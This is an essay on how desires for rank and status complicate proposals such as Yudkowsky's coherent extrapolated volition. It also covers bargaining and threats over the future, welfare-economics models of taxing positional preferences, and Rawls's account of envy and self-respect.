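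Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks what advice people would give to someone building a powerful AI, with each adviser's own name deleted from the advice. Dennis can't recommend himself, and Yudkowsky thinks his best remaining general advice is to ignore people who ask for the world. Dennis may still want the world, but no general policy he could offer other people would give it to him.

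Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares people with different values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if programmers built the other's figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence by rules they share. Marta and Paul could also agree on a rule, such as ranking whoever writes the more useful papers first. But the physicists both want the right figure, whatever it is, so the one who was wrong can be content to learn it. The chemist who loses may accept the result as fair and still wish they had won.

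### How much rank matters to people

Whether this conflict prevents agreement on other things depends on how strongly people care about rank. Under the relative wealth formula u = c − γC, equally shared growth benefits everyone if γ is below 1, so they can all want the same outcome. If one person got all the growth, each would want it to be themselves and no one else.

With γ above 1, they would still agree, but on a change that made everyone equally poorer.

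Rank works in a similar way. Let w be what one place is worth to a person, in units of consumption. If a change gives her g more units but moves her down d places, she gains

g − wd,

so she will accept it if w is less than g/d. Suppose a king in 4000 BC consumes 10 units and ranks first among 100 people, and someone offers him a comfortable modern life in which he consumes 60 units and ranks fiftieth. He gains 50 units and loses 49 places, so he should accept if a place is worth less to him than about 1.02 units. If he cares about nothing but rank, no amount of comfort, medicine or plumbing will persuade him.

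People who have discussed Yudkowsky's proposal online disagree about how many people are like that king. Some argue that the wish to be better than others makes human values almost as hard to reconcile as any values could be, since an AI cannot put everyone above everyone else. Others reply that people want status but that it doesn't dominate anyone's values. Natural selection gives members of one species broadly similar motives, so a person who cared only about status would be very strange.

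The reply is probably right about most people. A dictator who keeps his country poor because opening its borders might cost him his power may not be an exception. He may already have every luxury he wants, so extra wealth would bring him very little, and he could refuse it even if he cared only moderately about power. Still, a few people who cared only about rank would be enough to present an AI with a conflict. Marta and Paul could agree about medicine, housing and clean water and still both want the same rank.

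### The proposal, clause by clause

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from what he calls their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everything people want and to all of humanity at once. Yudkowsky defines it in a series of clauses that he describes as poetic.

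Humanity's volition is what we would wish "if we knew more", which excludes desires that depend on mistakes, like Fred's wish for box A. If Marta cared about the rankings only because she thought her heroes followed them, she would stop caring if she learned that they don't. But by assumption, she has already corrected such mistakes and still wants first place.

If we "thought faster", we would find better ways to get what we want. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Lena and Tom, who both work extra hours to outdo each other, would see that they could both be better off if neither did, and might want an agreement that made them stop. Marta and Paul would see that they can't both be first, but this isn't a reason for either of them in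 particular to give way.

The next clause concerns what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Marta's ambition would be excluded from her volition in the same way if she were ashamed of it. If she is glad to be ambitious, the person she wishes she were may be a more successful version of herself.

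We would also have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes this condition because people change through living with others, often for the better, so he doesn't want to extrapolate who Marta would become if she made all her decisions alone. After decades of working alongside Paul, Marta might be happy to see him win, or she might find him unbearable.

Under another clause, our wishes are extrapolated as we would want them to be. Yudkowsky explains that the AI should find out whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what his volition is. This clause may reduce conflict over rank more than any other, because a person can keep a desire without wanting it to influence a decision. A football coach wants his team to win, but he may want the referee to ignore that wish, provided the referee also ignores the other coach's. Similarly, Marta might want to be first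 without wanting a powerful AI to help her. Yudkowsky says people's volitions may agree more than their present opinions do, partly because there are desires they would rather leave out.

Marta might say yes, though. If she thinks Paul will ask for help, she may want her own wish included to cancel his. If she doesn't care how she comes first, she may want it included whether or not Paul asks.

### When the extrapolation gives no clear answer

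Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an AI could rely on an extrapolated wish. He admits that they are makeshift.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. In the earlier discussion of full information, Marta's feelings about first place depended on whether she first learned how much she would enjoy it or how much Paul would suffer. If so, there may be a 60 percent chance that she would want first place after reflection. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open in such cases and wait for people to decide.

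*Muddle* is self-contradiction. His example is a person who won't want a banana if she gets one but will complain if she doesn't. Many desires for rank may be like this. A man who longs to be head of his department may lose interest within a month of getting the job, but he would have been resentful for years if a colleague had gotten it.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Marta would readily agree that she doesn't want a ranking based on another man's citations, but she might need years of experience and argument to see why she would one day stop caring about rankings altogether. At a long distance, her later wishes would make no sense to her.

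### What the AI would do about rank

In Yudkowsky's account, a wish has coherence when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, without much spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might win over a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so this isn't a simple majority vote. He also says it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

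He also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it, especially when the wish comes from distant future selves. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

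Nobody's claim to first place seems likely to pass these tests. In a group of a thousand people who all want to be first, each claim has one supporter and 999 opponents. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the hatreds of two feuding peoples cancel out, while Gandhi's love for everyone and Martin Luther King's love for everyone add up.

People can more easily agree on the wish that nobody humiliate anyone. Almost everyone would want protection from humiliation, and each person can have it without anyone else losing it. Some people enjoy humiliating others, but many of them would be muddled about it, since they would hate to be humiliated themselves. Fulfilling the wish would also only require the AI to prevent something.

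| Wish | Who would share it | Who would oppose it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| That Marta come first | Marta and perhaps her friends | Paul and everyone else who wants first place | The AI does nothing |
| That everyone become richer | Nearly everyone | People with γ above 1 | The AI may help |
| That nobody humiliate anyone | Nearly everyone | Some people who enjoy it | The AI may prevent humiliation |
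| That a minority rank below everyone else | Perhaps much of the majority | The minority, strongly | It depends on how the AI weighs strength against numbers |

Requiring less agreement for a "no" need not abolish first places. Everyone except Paul would like Paul not to be first, and the same is true of everyone else, so if the AI acted on each of these wishes, nobody could be first at anything. But Yudkowsky requires less agreement only for ruling out a narrow range of futures, and somebody is first at something in nearly every possible future. Many people would also rather have a chance of winning than a guaranteed tie.

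The last row of the table is more worrying because the members of a large group may all want their group to rank above a smaller one. Individual wishes for rank cancel out, but this wish is the same for everyone in the large group. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of people turned out selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He considered having a "Last Judge" look at the outcome before the AI acted and decide whether to stop it. But he refused to write in a list of rights to rule such outcomes out, because he thought he would get some of them wrong.

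The protection for minorities is also weaker than the rules suggest. Two days after writing them, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence were "auxiliary", suited to running a pleasant world but not necessarily to the AI's first step. That first step is to work out what kind of system people would want, which may not be CEV at all. He feared that if this step required compromise, people could never get rid of a bad starting design, so he thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole system. Strong opposition might then no longer protect a minority.

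Yudkowsky discouraged guesses about what CEV would produce. Members of his mailing list had to donate $10 to his institute to argue about it for 48 hours. The table is such a guess, based on his rules without knowing what anyone would want after reflection.

### Could competition for status shape the extrapolation?

The clause about growing up together raises another difficulty, because people often compete for standing by showing how good they are. When everyone gives to charity, an ordinary gift stops impressing anyone, so people who want respect have to do more. In China, admiration for filial piety, the duty to honor and care for one's parents, grew more extreme over time, until people held up as a model someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. This change may have felt like moral progress to people at the time.

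If status competition drives changes in morality, an AI that extrapolated how people's values would change as they grew up together might extrapolate the competition too. After many imagined generations, everyone might agree on some demanding ideal, perhaps even one that condemns the desire for rank, because holding it brought respect. Their values would have converged, but that would not show what they would have valued if nobody had been trying to impress anyone.

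Yudkowsky partly foresaw this. He thought people's extrapolated volition might judge some social influences not worth including, such as the pull of the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But the competition would already have affected the judges' views, and they might regard the ideal as their best discovery.

One reply is that people caught up in an extreme morality don't really agree with it. They may be like a crowd ordered by a dictator to cheer at a parade, whose doubts remain but are hard to see. If so, reflecting without fear of losing respect should bring out their doubts. This seems plausible for the person cutting off flesh, who presumably had some wish not to, but less so for people whose ideal requires little sacrifice.

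The AI could also extrapolate people's values twice, once with everyone's moral opinions public and once with them private. An ideal that appeared only in the public version would probably be partly a result of competition for status. But people would also learn less from one another in the private version, so a difference between the two wouldn't prove that status was the cause. Yudkowsky allows an AI to try more than one reasonable definition of what humanity wants, as long as it tries only a few and doesn't force people to agree.

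### Why people may not converge at all

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that, even in good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would eventually understand what is good and want to bring it about.

They don't think today's widespread agreement is strong evidence that people's values would converge. Most people want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Marta would want money whether her final goal was to be first or to feed the hungry. When people have plenty of everything useful, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and their differences will matter more. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could magnify small differences, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten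 meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

Advice from a superintelligent AI would correct a person's factual mistakes, but she might not ask it to question her goals. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve goals they already have. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe people today as liking various things, including their own power, and wanting more of them.

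Abundance gives more reason for hope. A person's desires for herself usually weaken as she gets richer, since a fifth house adds less to her life than the first. The wish to help others weakens more slowly because there are always more people to help. So someone with even a mild wish to do good might spend nearly all of a vast fortune on it.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some selfish wants don't weaken in this way. A person might want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to herself. They also mention positional goods, imagining someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If the rival also wants to have more, each will keep building as long as the other does, and becoming a million times richer will only lead them to build more works.

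Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare what billionaires earn with what they give away. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as only weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people more generous. Some billionaires may plan to give most of their money later, and there is much more to buy with a galaxy than with a billion dollars.

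Their deeper argument is that convergence isn't guaranteed whether or not moral truths depend on what people think. If they don't, people might learn them and not be moved by them. If what is right depends on what each person would want after reflecting in the way she prefers, people have no particular reason to reach the same values, because they start with different ones and would choose different ways of reflecting.

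Desires for rank would put people in conflict even if none of this were true. Two copies of Marta with the same memories, character and way of reflecting would both conclude that "I" should be first, which would make them rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the related point that ordinary self-interest leads each person to care much more about avoiding her own starvation than about preventing starvation in general. But enough food would let everyone avoid starving, whereas the two Martas can't both be first.

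### Changing the people or their goals

People discussing this problem online have suggested several ways around it, such as creating artificial people to hold the low places. If nine artificial people ranked below ten real ones, the places would run from 1 to 19 and the average place would be 10. The lowest real person would hold that place, so all ten could satisfy a wish to be at least average, and none of them would be last.

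The same approach won't satisfy a wish to be first, because nine of the ten will still have someone above them. Each person could live in a separate world and rule over artificial people, but Marta wants to rank above Paul, not above nineteen imitation chemists. If the artificial people had no feelings, ranking above them might mean as little as beating a simple chess program. If they had feelings, someone would have created them to be inferior. Designers could make them enjoy it, but Forethought warns that servitude may be bad even for beings who enjoy it.

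Another suggestion is that the AI leave the existing rankings as they are and satisfy everyone's other wishes as far as possible. In the formula above, nobody would drop any places, so everyone who gained consumption would be better off than now, however much they cared about rank. The proposal also has a practical motive, since building such an AI might require the cooperation of powerful people, who would be more willing to help if they could keep their places.

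The proposal makes everyone better off only compared with the present. A woman it ranks last could point to another arrangement, equally good in every other respect, that ranks her fifth. Her objection would be strong and clear, so CEV's rules for coherence wouldn't produce the proposal. It would be a bargain with people who already have power.

The AI might instead change people's goals, as part of a compromise they would accept. Lena and Tom, who are equally able, might both agree to stop wanting to outdo each other, since that would save them the extra hours. But if Lena expected to win nearly every time, she might refuse, because saving the hours would mean giving up her victories.

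### Is the conflict worth keeping?

Some people would object to such a compromise even if everyone accepted it. In the forum post *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment* (2025), Davidmanheim and a co-author argue that it is good for people's values to conflict, because the tension gives life meaning. They worry that an AI designed to dissolve disagreements would make status merely decorative and stunt people's growth. They compare such an AI to a parent who always says yes and ends up with spoiled children. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought which holds that institutions should contain conflict instead of ending it.

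Yudkowsky can answer much of this. CEV acts only where people's wishes agree, so it would leave Marta and Paul to compete. If people still valued rivalry after reflection, their wish for rivalries to exist might itself be coherent. He also guessed that people would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid rather than do humanity's work for it.

The objection is stronger against changing people's goals. Suppose an AI predicted that Marta and Paul would become close friends after twenty years of rivalry, and made them friends tomorrow. They would have the friendship without the arguments, the papers they would have written to answer each other, or the evening when Paul would have admitted she was right about clay. They might both feel that the AI had taken something from them, even though they would eventually have wanted the friendship anyway.

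But a conflict can be valuable for some people and miserable for others. A chemist who has spent thirty years in last place may not agree that the ranking gives her life meaning. Disagreements about what is right also differ from contests over rank, since two neighbors can argue about a town's rules all their lives as equals. Someone could therefore welcome lasting disagreement and still want to be rid of desires for rank. People may also put up with disagreement today partly because they depend on one another. A group with a powerful enough AI might no longer need anyone else, and so might have less reason to accept losing.

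### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade than about convergence, because people who want different things can often each get most of what they want. If some people would be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and others wanted to fill the universe with happy beings, the first group could keep our galaxy and leave everything else to the second.

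Trade works less well between people whose wishes are similar. Two people who both care about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Rivals for rank are an extreme case because they want the same position, but they may want it to different degrees. Suppose Ben is about to become leader of his party, which is worth 6 to him but would be worth 10 to Ana. She could promise to support a new school in his town if he withdraws. The school is worth 8 to him, and supporting it would be a loss of 3 to her. Ben would then get 8 instead of 6, and Ana would get 7 instead of nothing.

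Compensating the loser won't work if each person would give up everything else for the place, or if the winner has to earn the place for it to be worth having. A runner who pays her rival to slow down gets the medal, but she hasn't shown that she is faster. If Marta wanted to be richer than Paul, she couldn't buy his agreement with money, because every dollar she paid him would put her two dollars further behind.

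When two people want different kinds of juice and you can bring only one, Arbital suggests looking for a kind they both like and, failing that, perhaps flipping a coin. Marta and Paul might likewise accept a coin toss as a fair way to settle which of them the AI should help. A group of a thousand would be harder to persuade, since each person would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

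Bargaining also gives people an opportunity to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. People who want others to do badly are more dangerous still, because they would be willing to carry out their threats.

In a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how much power such people could gain. The example concerns a procedure in which people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides for everyone. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a good world, worth 1 to every ordinary person, and one would create a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each of them. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect

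0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse for the 99 than getting nothing, so they would do better to let the other person use all the resources as he liked, as long as he didn't create the hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random choice of dictator.

A person who only wants to be first doesn't need anyone to suffer, since she can be first by a small margin. But McAdams's list of desires for rank also includes the desire to lead by as much as possible, and someone with that desire can get ahead just as well by making others worse off as by doing better herself. In the formula for relative wealth, someone with a γ of 3 gains three times as much when the average falls by one unit as when her own consumption rises by one unit and the average stays the same. If a few people still had such a desire after reflection, a badly designed bargain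 would reward them for it.

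## Should desires for rank count when people's interests are added up?

Like bargaining, adding up people's interests can reward people for wanting others to do badly. Governments often have to act without everyone's agreement. Economists who advise them usually estimate how well off each person would be under each policy and add up the results to get a total they call "social welfare". If Marta passes Paul in the citation rankings, she is delighted and he is miserable. Someone who counts everything people care about would count her delight as a gain and his misery as a loss. Several economists and philosophers think that some gains and losses of this kind don't belong in the total.

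### Reasons to leave them out

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, measures how well off people are by their "informed preferences", the preferences they would have if fully informed. This would exclude some desires for rank, because Harsanyi thinks that people who come to value a means for its own sake may organize their lives around making money or seeking status, against their own informed preferences.

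Harsanyi also excludes some wishes that would survive full information. In 1977 he listed "sadism, resentment, or malice" (quoted in Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner's 2020 paper *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*), and in his essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior" he also includes envy. He reasons there that we give weight to other people's wishes out of goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

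The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), relied on a different premise, that each person should count for one and nobody for more than one. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people themselves have or do, from external preferences, which are about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and some residents who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their votes, each swimmer benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own. External preferences can also express contempt, as when people want members of another race to have less.

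Robert Goodin's "Laundering Preferences" (1986) makes the more general claim that a government doesn't have to take people's wishes as it finds them. As Aronsson and colleagues summarize it, private preferences are fit for a government to act on only after somebody has laundered them. Aronsson and colleagues give the Rwandan genocide of 1994 as an extreme case. If most of the Hutu majority supported killing the Tutsi minority, a sum that respected every preference would have counted that support in favor of the killing.

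### Do the arguments apply to Marta?

These arguments give no reason to ignore people who want to keep up with others only as a means to something else, like the parents Frank describes who stretch to buy a house near a decent school. The arguments are also weaker against Marta than against a sadist. She wants to be first by fair means and would be just as pleased if Paul were happy in second place. Harsanyi's premise excludes the wish that Paul suffer, but Marta has no such wish.

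Harsanyi's own principles make it hard to go further. He imagines Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities. But if Peter doesn't care whether mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, the observer may not say he chose wrongly on that ground. Harsanyi holds that we can criticize a preference only on the basis of the person's own informed preferences or other people's morally protected interests. Marta has passed the first test, and it isn't clear that Paul has a protected interest in staying first.

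Dworkin's worry about counting someone twice would exclude the wishes of Marta's friends that she come first, since counting them would give her extra votes, but her own wish would still count once. His argument is strongest against counting a majority's desire that a minority rank below it.

It is also hard to say whether Marta's wish is external. It is partly about Paul, because she can get it if his total falls, and partly about her own career. Dworkin recognized mixed cases, such as a white student who wants white classmates. The student's preference is about the company he keeps, but it usually depends on contempt for black people, and Dworkin thought this was enough to taint it. Marta's wish doesn't depend on contempt for Paul. Greaves and Lederman face a related problem in defining well-being. They think a theory based on preferences should count only self-regarding ones, which excludes,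 for example, those that lead a person to give to charity, but they say that where to draw the line is a somewhat subtle matter.

The formula for relative wealth doesn't help to separate personal preferences from external ones, because the same preference can be written in two ways. Written as c − γC, where c is a person's own consumption and C is other people's, it seems to combine a wish for consumption with a dislike of what others have, which would be external. Written as (1 − γ)c + γ(c − C), it seems to combine a wish for consumption with a wish about one's own place. A government that wants to exclude the objectionable part has to decide which version to use.

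### Envy and pride

Paul's misery and Marta's delight come from the same comparison, so someone who excludes his misery because it is envy needs a reason to count her delight. The earlier example, in which one person in a group of ten gets an extra unit and γ is 0.4 for everyone, shows how much this matters. The unit itself is worth 0.6 to her, and being further above the average is worth another 0.36. The other nine each lose 0.04 by falling further below the average, which adds up to 0.36.

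| What goes into the sum | Calculation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both her pride and their envy | 0.6 + 0.36 − 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Her pride only | 0.6 + 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Their envy only | 0.6 − 0.36 | 0.24 |

Counting only pride would overstate the value of every success and lead a government to encourage contests that Lena and Tom would be glad to escape, while counting only envy would understate that value. Counting both gives the same total as counting neither, at least if everyone cares equally about how they compare with the average.

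If envy is excluded because it is hostile, then hostile wishes should be excluded on both sides, since a winner can gloat and a loser may only want to climb. If relieving pain matters more than giving pleasure, that is a reason to give Paul's misery more weight, not less.

### Two kinds of government

Economists model the choice by comparing two imaginary governments. A *welfarist* government respects everything people care about, including how they compare with others. A *paternalist* government respects all their other preferences but gives no weight to their concern with comparison, and wants people to behave as if they didn't have it. Aronsson and colleagues take no side, but point out that a paternalist government in this sense needn't be a tyranny, since it can use taxes to change people's incentives while leaving them free to choose.

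Suppose a person's well-being depends on her consumption c, on how far she is above the average, d = c − C, and on the hours h that she works:

u(c, d) − v(h).

Let u_c be what she gains from one more unit of consumption if d stays the same, and u_d what she gains from being one unit further above the average if c stays the same. When she consumes one more unit, she gains u_c + u_d. The share of this gain that comes from the comparison is the degree of positionality:

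γ = u_d / (u_c + u_d).

In the simpler formula c − γC, it is just γ.

Now imagine a large group of identical people who each earn one unit an hour. Each ignores her tiny effect on the average, so she works until an extra hour costs her as much as it seems to bring:

u_c + u_d = v′(h).

But everyone makes the same choice, so nobody gets ahead and d stays at zero. The welfarist government knows this, and would want people to stop sooner, when

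u_c = v′(h).

The paternalist government wants the same hours for a different reason. It gives no weight to u_d in the first place. Either government can get what it wants by taxing pay at a rate t and returning the money in equal shares. People then work until (1 − t)(u_c + u_d) = v′(h), which gives the right hours if

t = u_d / (u_c + u_d) = γ.

The best tax rate therefore equals the degree of positionality. For example, suppose γ is 0.4 and working h hours a day reduces a person's well-being by h²/20. Without a tax, everyone works 10 hours a day and has a well-being of 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1. With a 40 percent tax, everyone works 6 hours and has a well-being of 0.6 × 6 − 1.8 = 1.8. They consume less, but they have four more free hours a day and are no further behind anyone else.

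This result depends on which part of the preference the paternalist government removes. The economists' paternalist removes the wish to be ahead, γ(c − C), which leaves each unit worth 0.6. If it removed only the dislike of others' consumption, −γC, it would value each unit at 1, as the people themselves do, and let them go on working 10 hours. So a government that had decided to ignore envy might want either a 40 percent tax or no tax.

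### Why the two often agree

*Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018), named after the economist Thorstein Veblen, who described how people spend money to display their wealth, compares the two governments when people differ in how much they can earn. Concern with relative consumption typically leads the welfarist government to raise marginal tax rates, the rates on the last unit people earn. The paternalist government's rules for these rates are often very similar, although it isn't trying to prevent the harm that people do to one another by spending. According to Aronsson and colleagues, the 2018 study's simulations also often gave similar tax levels and similar redistribution from rich to poor.

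This is because the harm and the supposed mistake are usually about the same size. When a person spends more, the harm to others depends on how much they care about the average, while her mistake, in the paternalist's eyes, depends on how much she cares about it. If everyone compares herself with the average and cares about it equally, the harm and the mistake are equal. In a working-paper version of the same study, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2017) found identical tax rules in this case when the government can tax people directly according to their ability to earn. An earlier version of *Paternalism against Veblen* also found them identical when people compare themselves only with others of their own type, such as doctors with doctors. Some differences remain when the government can't observe earning ability and has to allow for people who might hide it by working less.

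The two governments disagree more when people care about rank to different degrees. Suppose that half the group in the example has a γ of 0.2 and the other half 0.6. The harm that anyone's extra spending does to the others depends on their average γ, which is 0.4, so the welfarist would tax everyone at 40 percent. The paternalist would tax each person to correct her own mistake, at 20 or 60 percent, so the first half would work 8 hours and the second half 4. The welfarist would also tax a person who didn't care about rank at all, because her spending makes other people feel poorer, while the paternalist would not. She could reasonably complain that the welfarist was taxing her because her neighbors are envious.

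### When one sees too much spending and the other too much saving

Comparing their consumption with others' leads people to spend more, while comparing their wealth leads them to save more, so the two effects can cancel out. Aronsson and colleagues study an economy of identical people who also value wealth for its own sake and who compare themselves partly with foreigners, whom they see on television and social media.

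Let x be the degree of positionality for consumption and y the degree for wealth. The paternalist government compares x with y, and if x is larger, it thinks people spend too much. The welfarist government counts only comparisons with compatriots, because it can lower average consumption at home by getting everyone to spend less, but it can't do so abroad. If a is the share of the consumption comparison that people make with compatriots, and b is the same share for wealth, it compares a·x with b·y.

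Suppose x is 0.5 and y is 0.4, and people make half of their consumption comparisons but nine-tenths of their wealth comparisons at home.

| | Pull toward spending | Pull toward saving | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | 0.5 | 0.4 | People spend too much | Tax consumption |
| Welfarist | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | People save too much | Tax income from savings |

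The governments could also use a single tax on income from savings, with a negative tax acting as a subsidy. Let M be the amount of consumption a person would give up in a year in order to own one more unit of wealth. If x and y stay constant over time, the right tax per unit of wealth is

M(y − x)/(1 − x) for the paternalist, and

M(by − ax)/(1 − ax) for the welfarist.

With the numbers above, the paternalist would pay people a subsidy of 0.2M, while the welfarist would charge the same people a tax of about 0.15M.

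Ghosh and Wendner (2017), whose earlier model in *Positional Preferences* has the same split, say that choosing between the two standards is a philosophical question rather than a purely economic one. That is true, but in this example the governments disagree largely because the welfarist government's power stops at the border. It treats getting ahead of foreigners as a real benefit to its citizens, although the foreigners lose by it. When Aronsson and colleagues imagine a single government for two identical countries, the welfarist and paternalist versions agree again. Separate paternalist governments also reach this outcome on their own, but separate welfarist governments, which are in much the same position as Lena and Tom, typically don't.

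The philosophical disagreement is clearer in a case that doesn't involve spending or saving. Suppose a town of 100 people could publish a list of everyone's income. The 50 people in the upper half would enjoy this and gain 1 each, while the 50 in the lower half would suffer and lose 2 each. A welfarist would refuse to publish the list because the total is −50. A paternalist would see no reason either way, and someone who excluded only envy would publish it for a gain of 50. Yudkowsky's proposal would let such wishes oppose one another rather than exclude them in advance.

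The economist Ng thinks social evaluation should count people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, only so far as it affects their own feelings. On this view, the wish that a neighbor were poorer wouldn't count in itself, but the shame of seeing one's name near the bottom of the list still could. A resident who lies awake over the list is suffering, even if a comparison is the cause. Rawls thought some envy is excusable when it comes from a loss of self-respect.

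## Is envy ever reasonable, and can a just society keep it in check?

Nadia cleans the offices of a law firm whose partners earn forty times as much as she does. Suppose she could vote for a tax that would cost each partner $50,000 a year and her $200, and pay for nothing she wants. If she would vote for it just to bring the partners down, she envies them in the sense Rawls (1999) uses in *A Theory of Justice*.

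Rawls defines envy as a tendency to view other people's greater good with hostility even though it takes nothing away from us. An envious person will give up something of her own to narrow the gap, which may leave both sides with less. He therefore counts envy as a vice. By his definition, Ines doesn't envy Omar when she wishes he were poorer, because his wealth keeps her from getting the plot by the sea.

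### Envy, resentment and self-respect

Some of what people call envy is harmless. In Rawls's terms, a friend who tells Nadia that she envies her happy marriage is expressing benign envy, since she doesn't want the marriage to be any less happy. Envy is emulative when seeing what others have makus work for something similar, as it would if the partners' example led Nadia to take evening classes in law. Marta's wish to pass Paul is emulative as long as she tries to do it by writing better papers. It would be hostile if she were willing to lose some of her own citations so that he would lose more.

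Resentment differs from envy because it is a moral feeling. If Nadia resents the partners' pay, she must think it results from unjust institutions or somebody's wrongdoing, and she must be ready to say what was unjust. She could envy them without any such reason. Many of the players who paid to destroy other people's money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment may have felt resentment, since they burned money from gifts much more readily than money that others had won. Rawls gives the example of poor peasant societies where envy seems to be everywhere. If the villagers believe total wealth is fixed, they will see every neighbor's gain as somebody else's loss, and what looks like envy may be resentment, even if that belief is false.

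The better-off can have similar faults. A partner who would pay to keep cleaners out of his swimming club, though he would lose nothing by sharing it, is spiteful in Rawls's terms.

Rawls defines self-respect as a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out, together with confidence that she can carry them out so far as it depends on her. Without it, he writes, "nothing may seem worth doing". People get it from using their abilities in ways that interest them and from being appreciated by people they esteem. He thinks it is perhaps the most important of the primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever else they want, such as liberty and income.

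Rawls calls envy excusable when a person's lower position damages her self-respect and it would be unreasonable to expect her to feel differently. He says such envy isn't irrational, because acting on it would make her better off, and that she can resent a society that has made her envious.

Having less money could do this because people often treat money as evidence of qualities that others value, such as wit or courage. Rawls says that people feel shame at lacking such qualities, while lacking property is in itself a reason for regret. Adam Smith, whom Cass quotes, observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, yet a day laborer in the Europe of Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. People assumed that only very bad conduct could make anyone so poor.

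### Leaving envy out, then checking for it

Rawls looks for principles of justice by imagining people who choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or what they want from life. He assumes that people in this "original position" don't envy one another, because he thinks that principles of justice shouldn't depend on accidents of temperament and that, without this assumption, we might not be able to say what the people would agree on.

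He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and position only if everyone has a fair opportunity to get the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. This last condition is the "difference principle".

The assumption about envy greatly affects the result. Suppose people must choose between a society in which everyone consumes 20 and one in which the poorest consume 24 and the average is 60. The difference principle favors the unequal society, because the poorest have more there. But under the formula for relative wealth, u = c − γC, one of the poorest would have a well-being of 24 − 60γ there and 20 − 20γ in the equal society, so she would prefer equality if her γ were above 0.1. Willingness to give up 4 units so that others have less is envy in Rawls's sense, unless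 she minds their wealth because she loses something by it, as Ines does. He says that people in the original position would choose strict equality only if they were envious enough, and with these numbers they wouldn't need to be very envious.

In the second part of his argument, Rawls asks how people would feel if they lived under the chosen principles. If the resulting envy made the society unworkable or bad for its members, the people in the original position would have to reconsider their choice. He is mainly concerned with "general" envy, which poorer people feel toward richer people for the kinds of advantages they have. "Particular" envy is what a losing candidate feels toward the winner of the office he wanted. Rawls thinks some particular envy would exist in any society.

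The two-part argument also gives Rawls an answer to conservatives who say that demands for equality express envy. *The problem of envy in ideal and nonideal theory* (Kuhn de Oliveira 2024) traces this charge from a remark by Karl Marx about a crude form of communism to Friedrich Hayek and the sociologist Helmut Schoeck, who used it against redistribution. Schoeck thought that egalitarian reformers were turning their envy into institutions. Rawls replies that people who felt no envy would still choose his principles, though he allows that demands for strict equality might come from envy.

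### Why a just society might arouse less envy

Rawls thinks people are most prone to hostile envy when they lack confidence in their own worth and abilities, when life in their society often reminds them of this painfully, and when they see nothing constructive to do about it. He thinks a just society would weaken each of these conditions.

Nadia would have more confidence in her worth because she would have the same basic rights as the partners, and public officials wouldn't rank her way of life below theirs. Everyone would understand that the partners earn more because the arrangement benefits people like her, and nobody would think the partners were morally more deserving. So her lower pay would give her no reason to think she was inferior.

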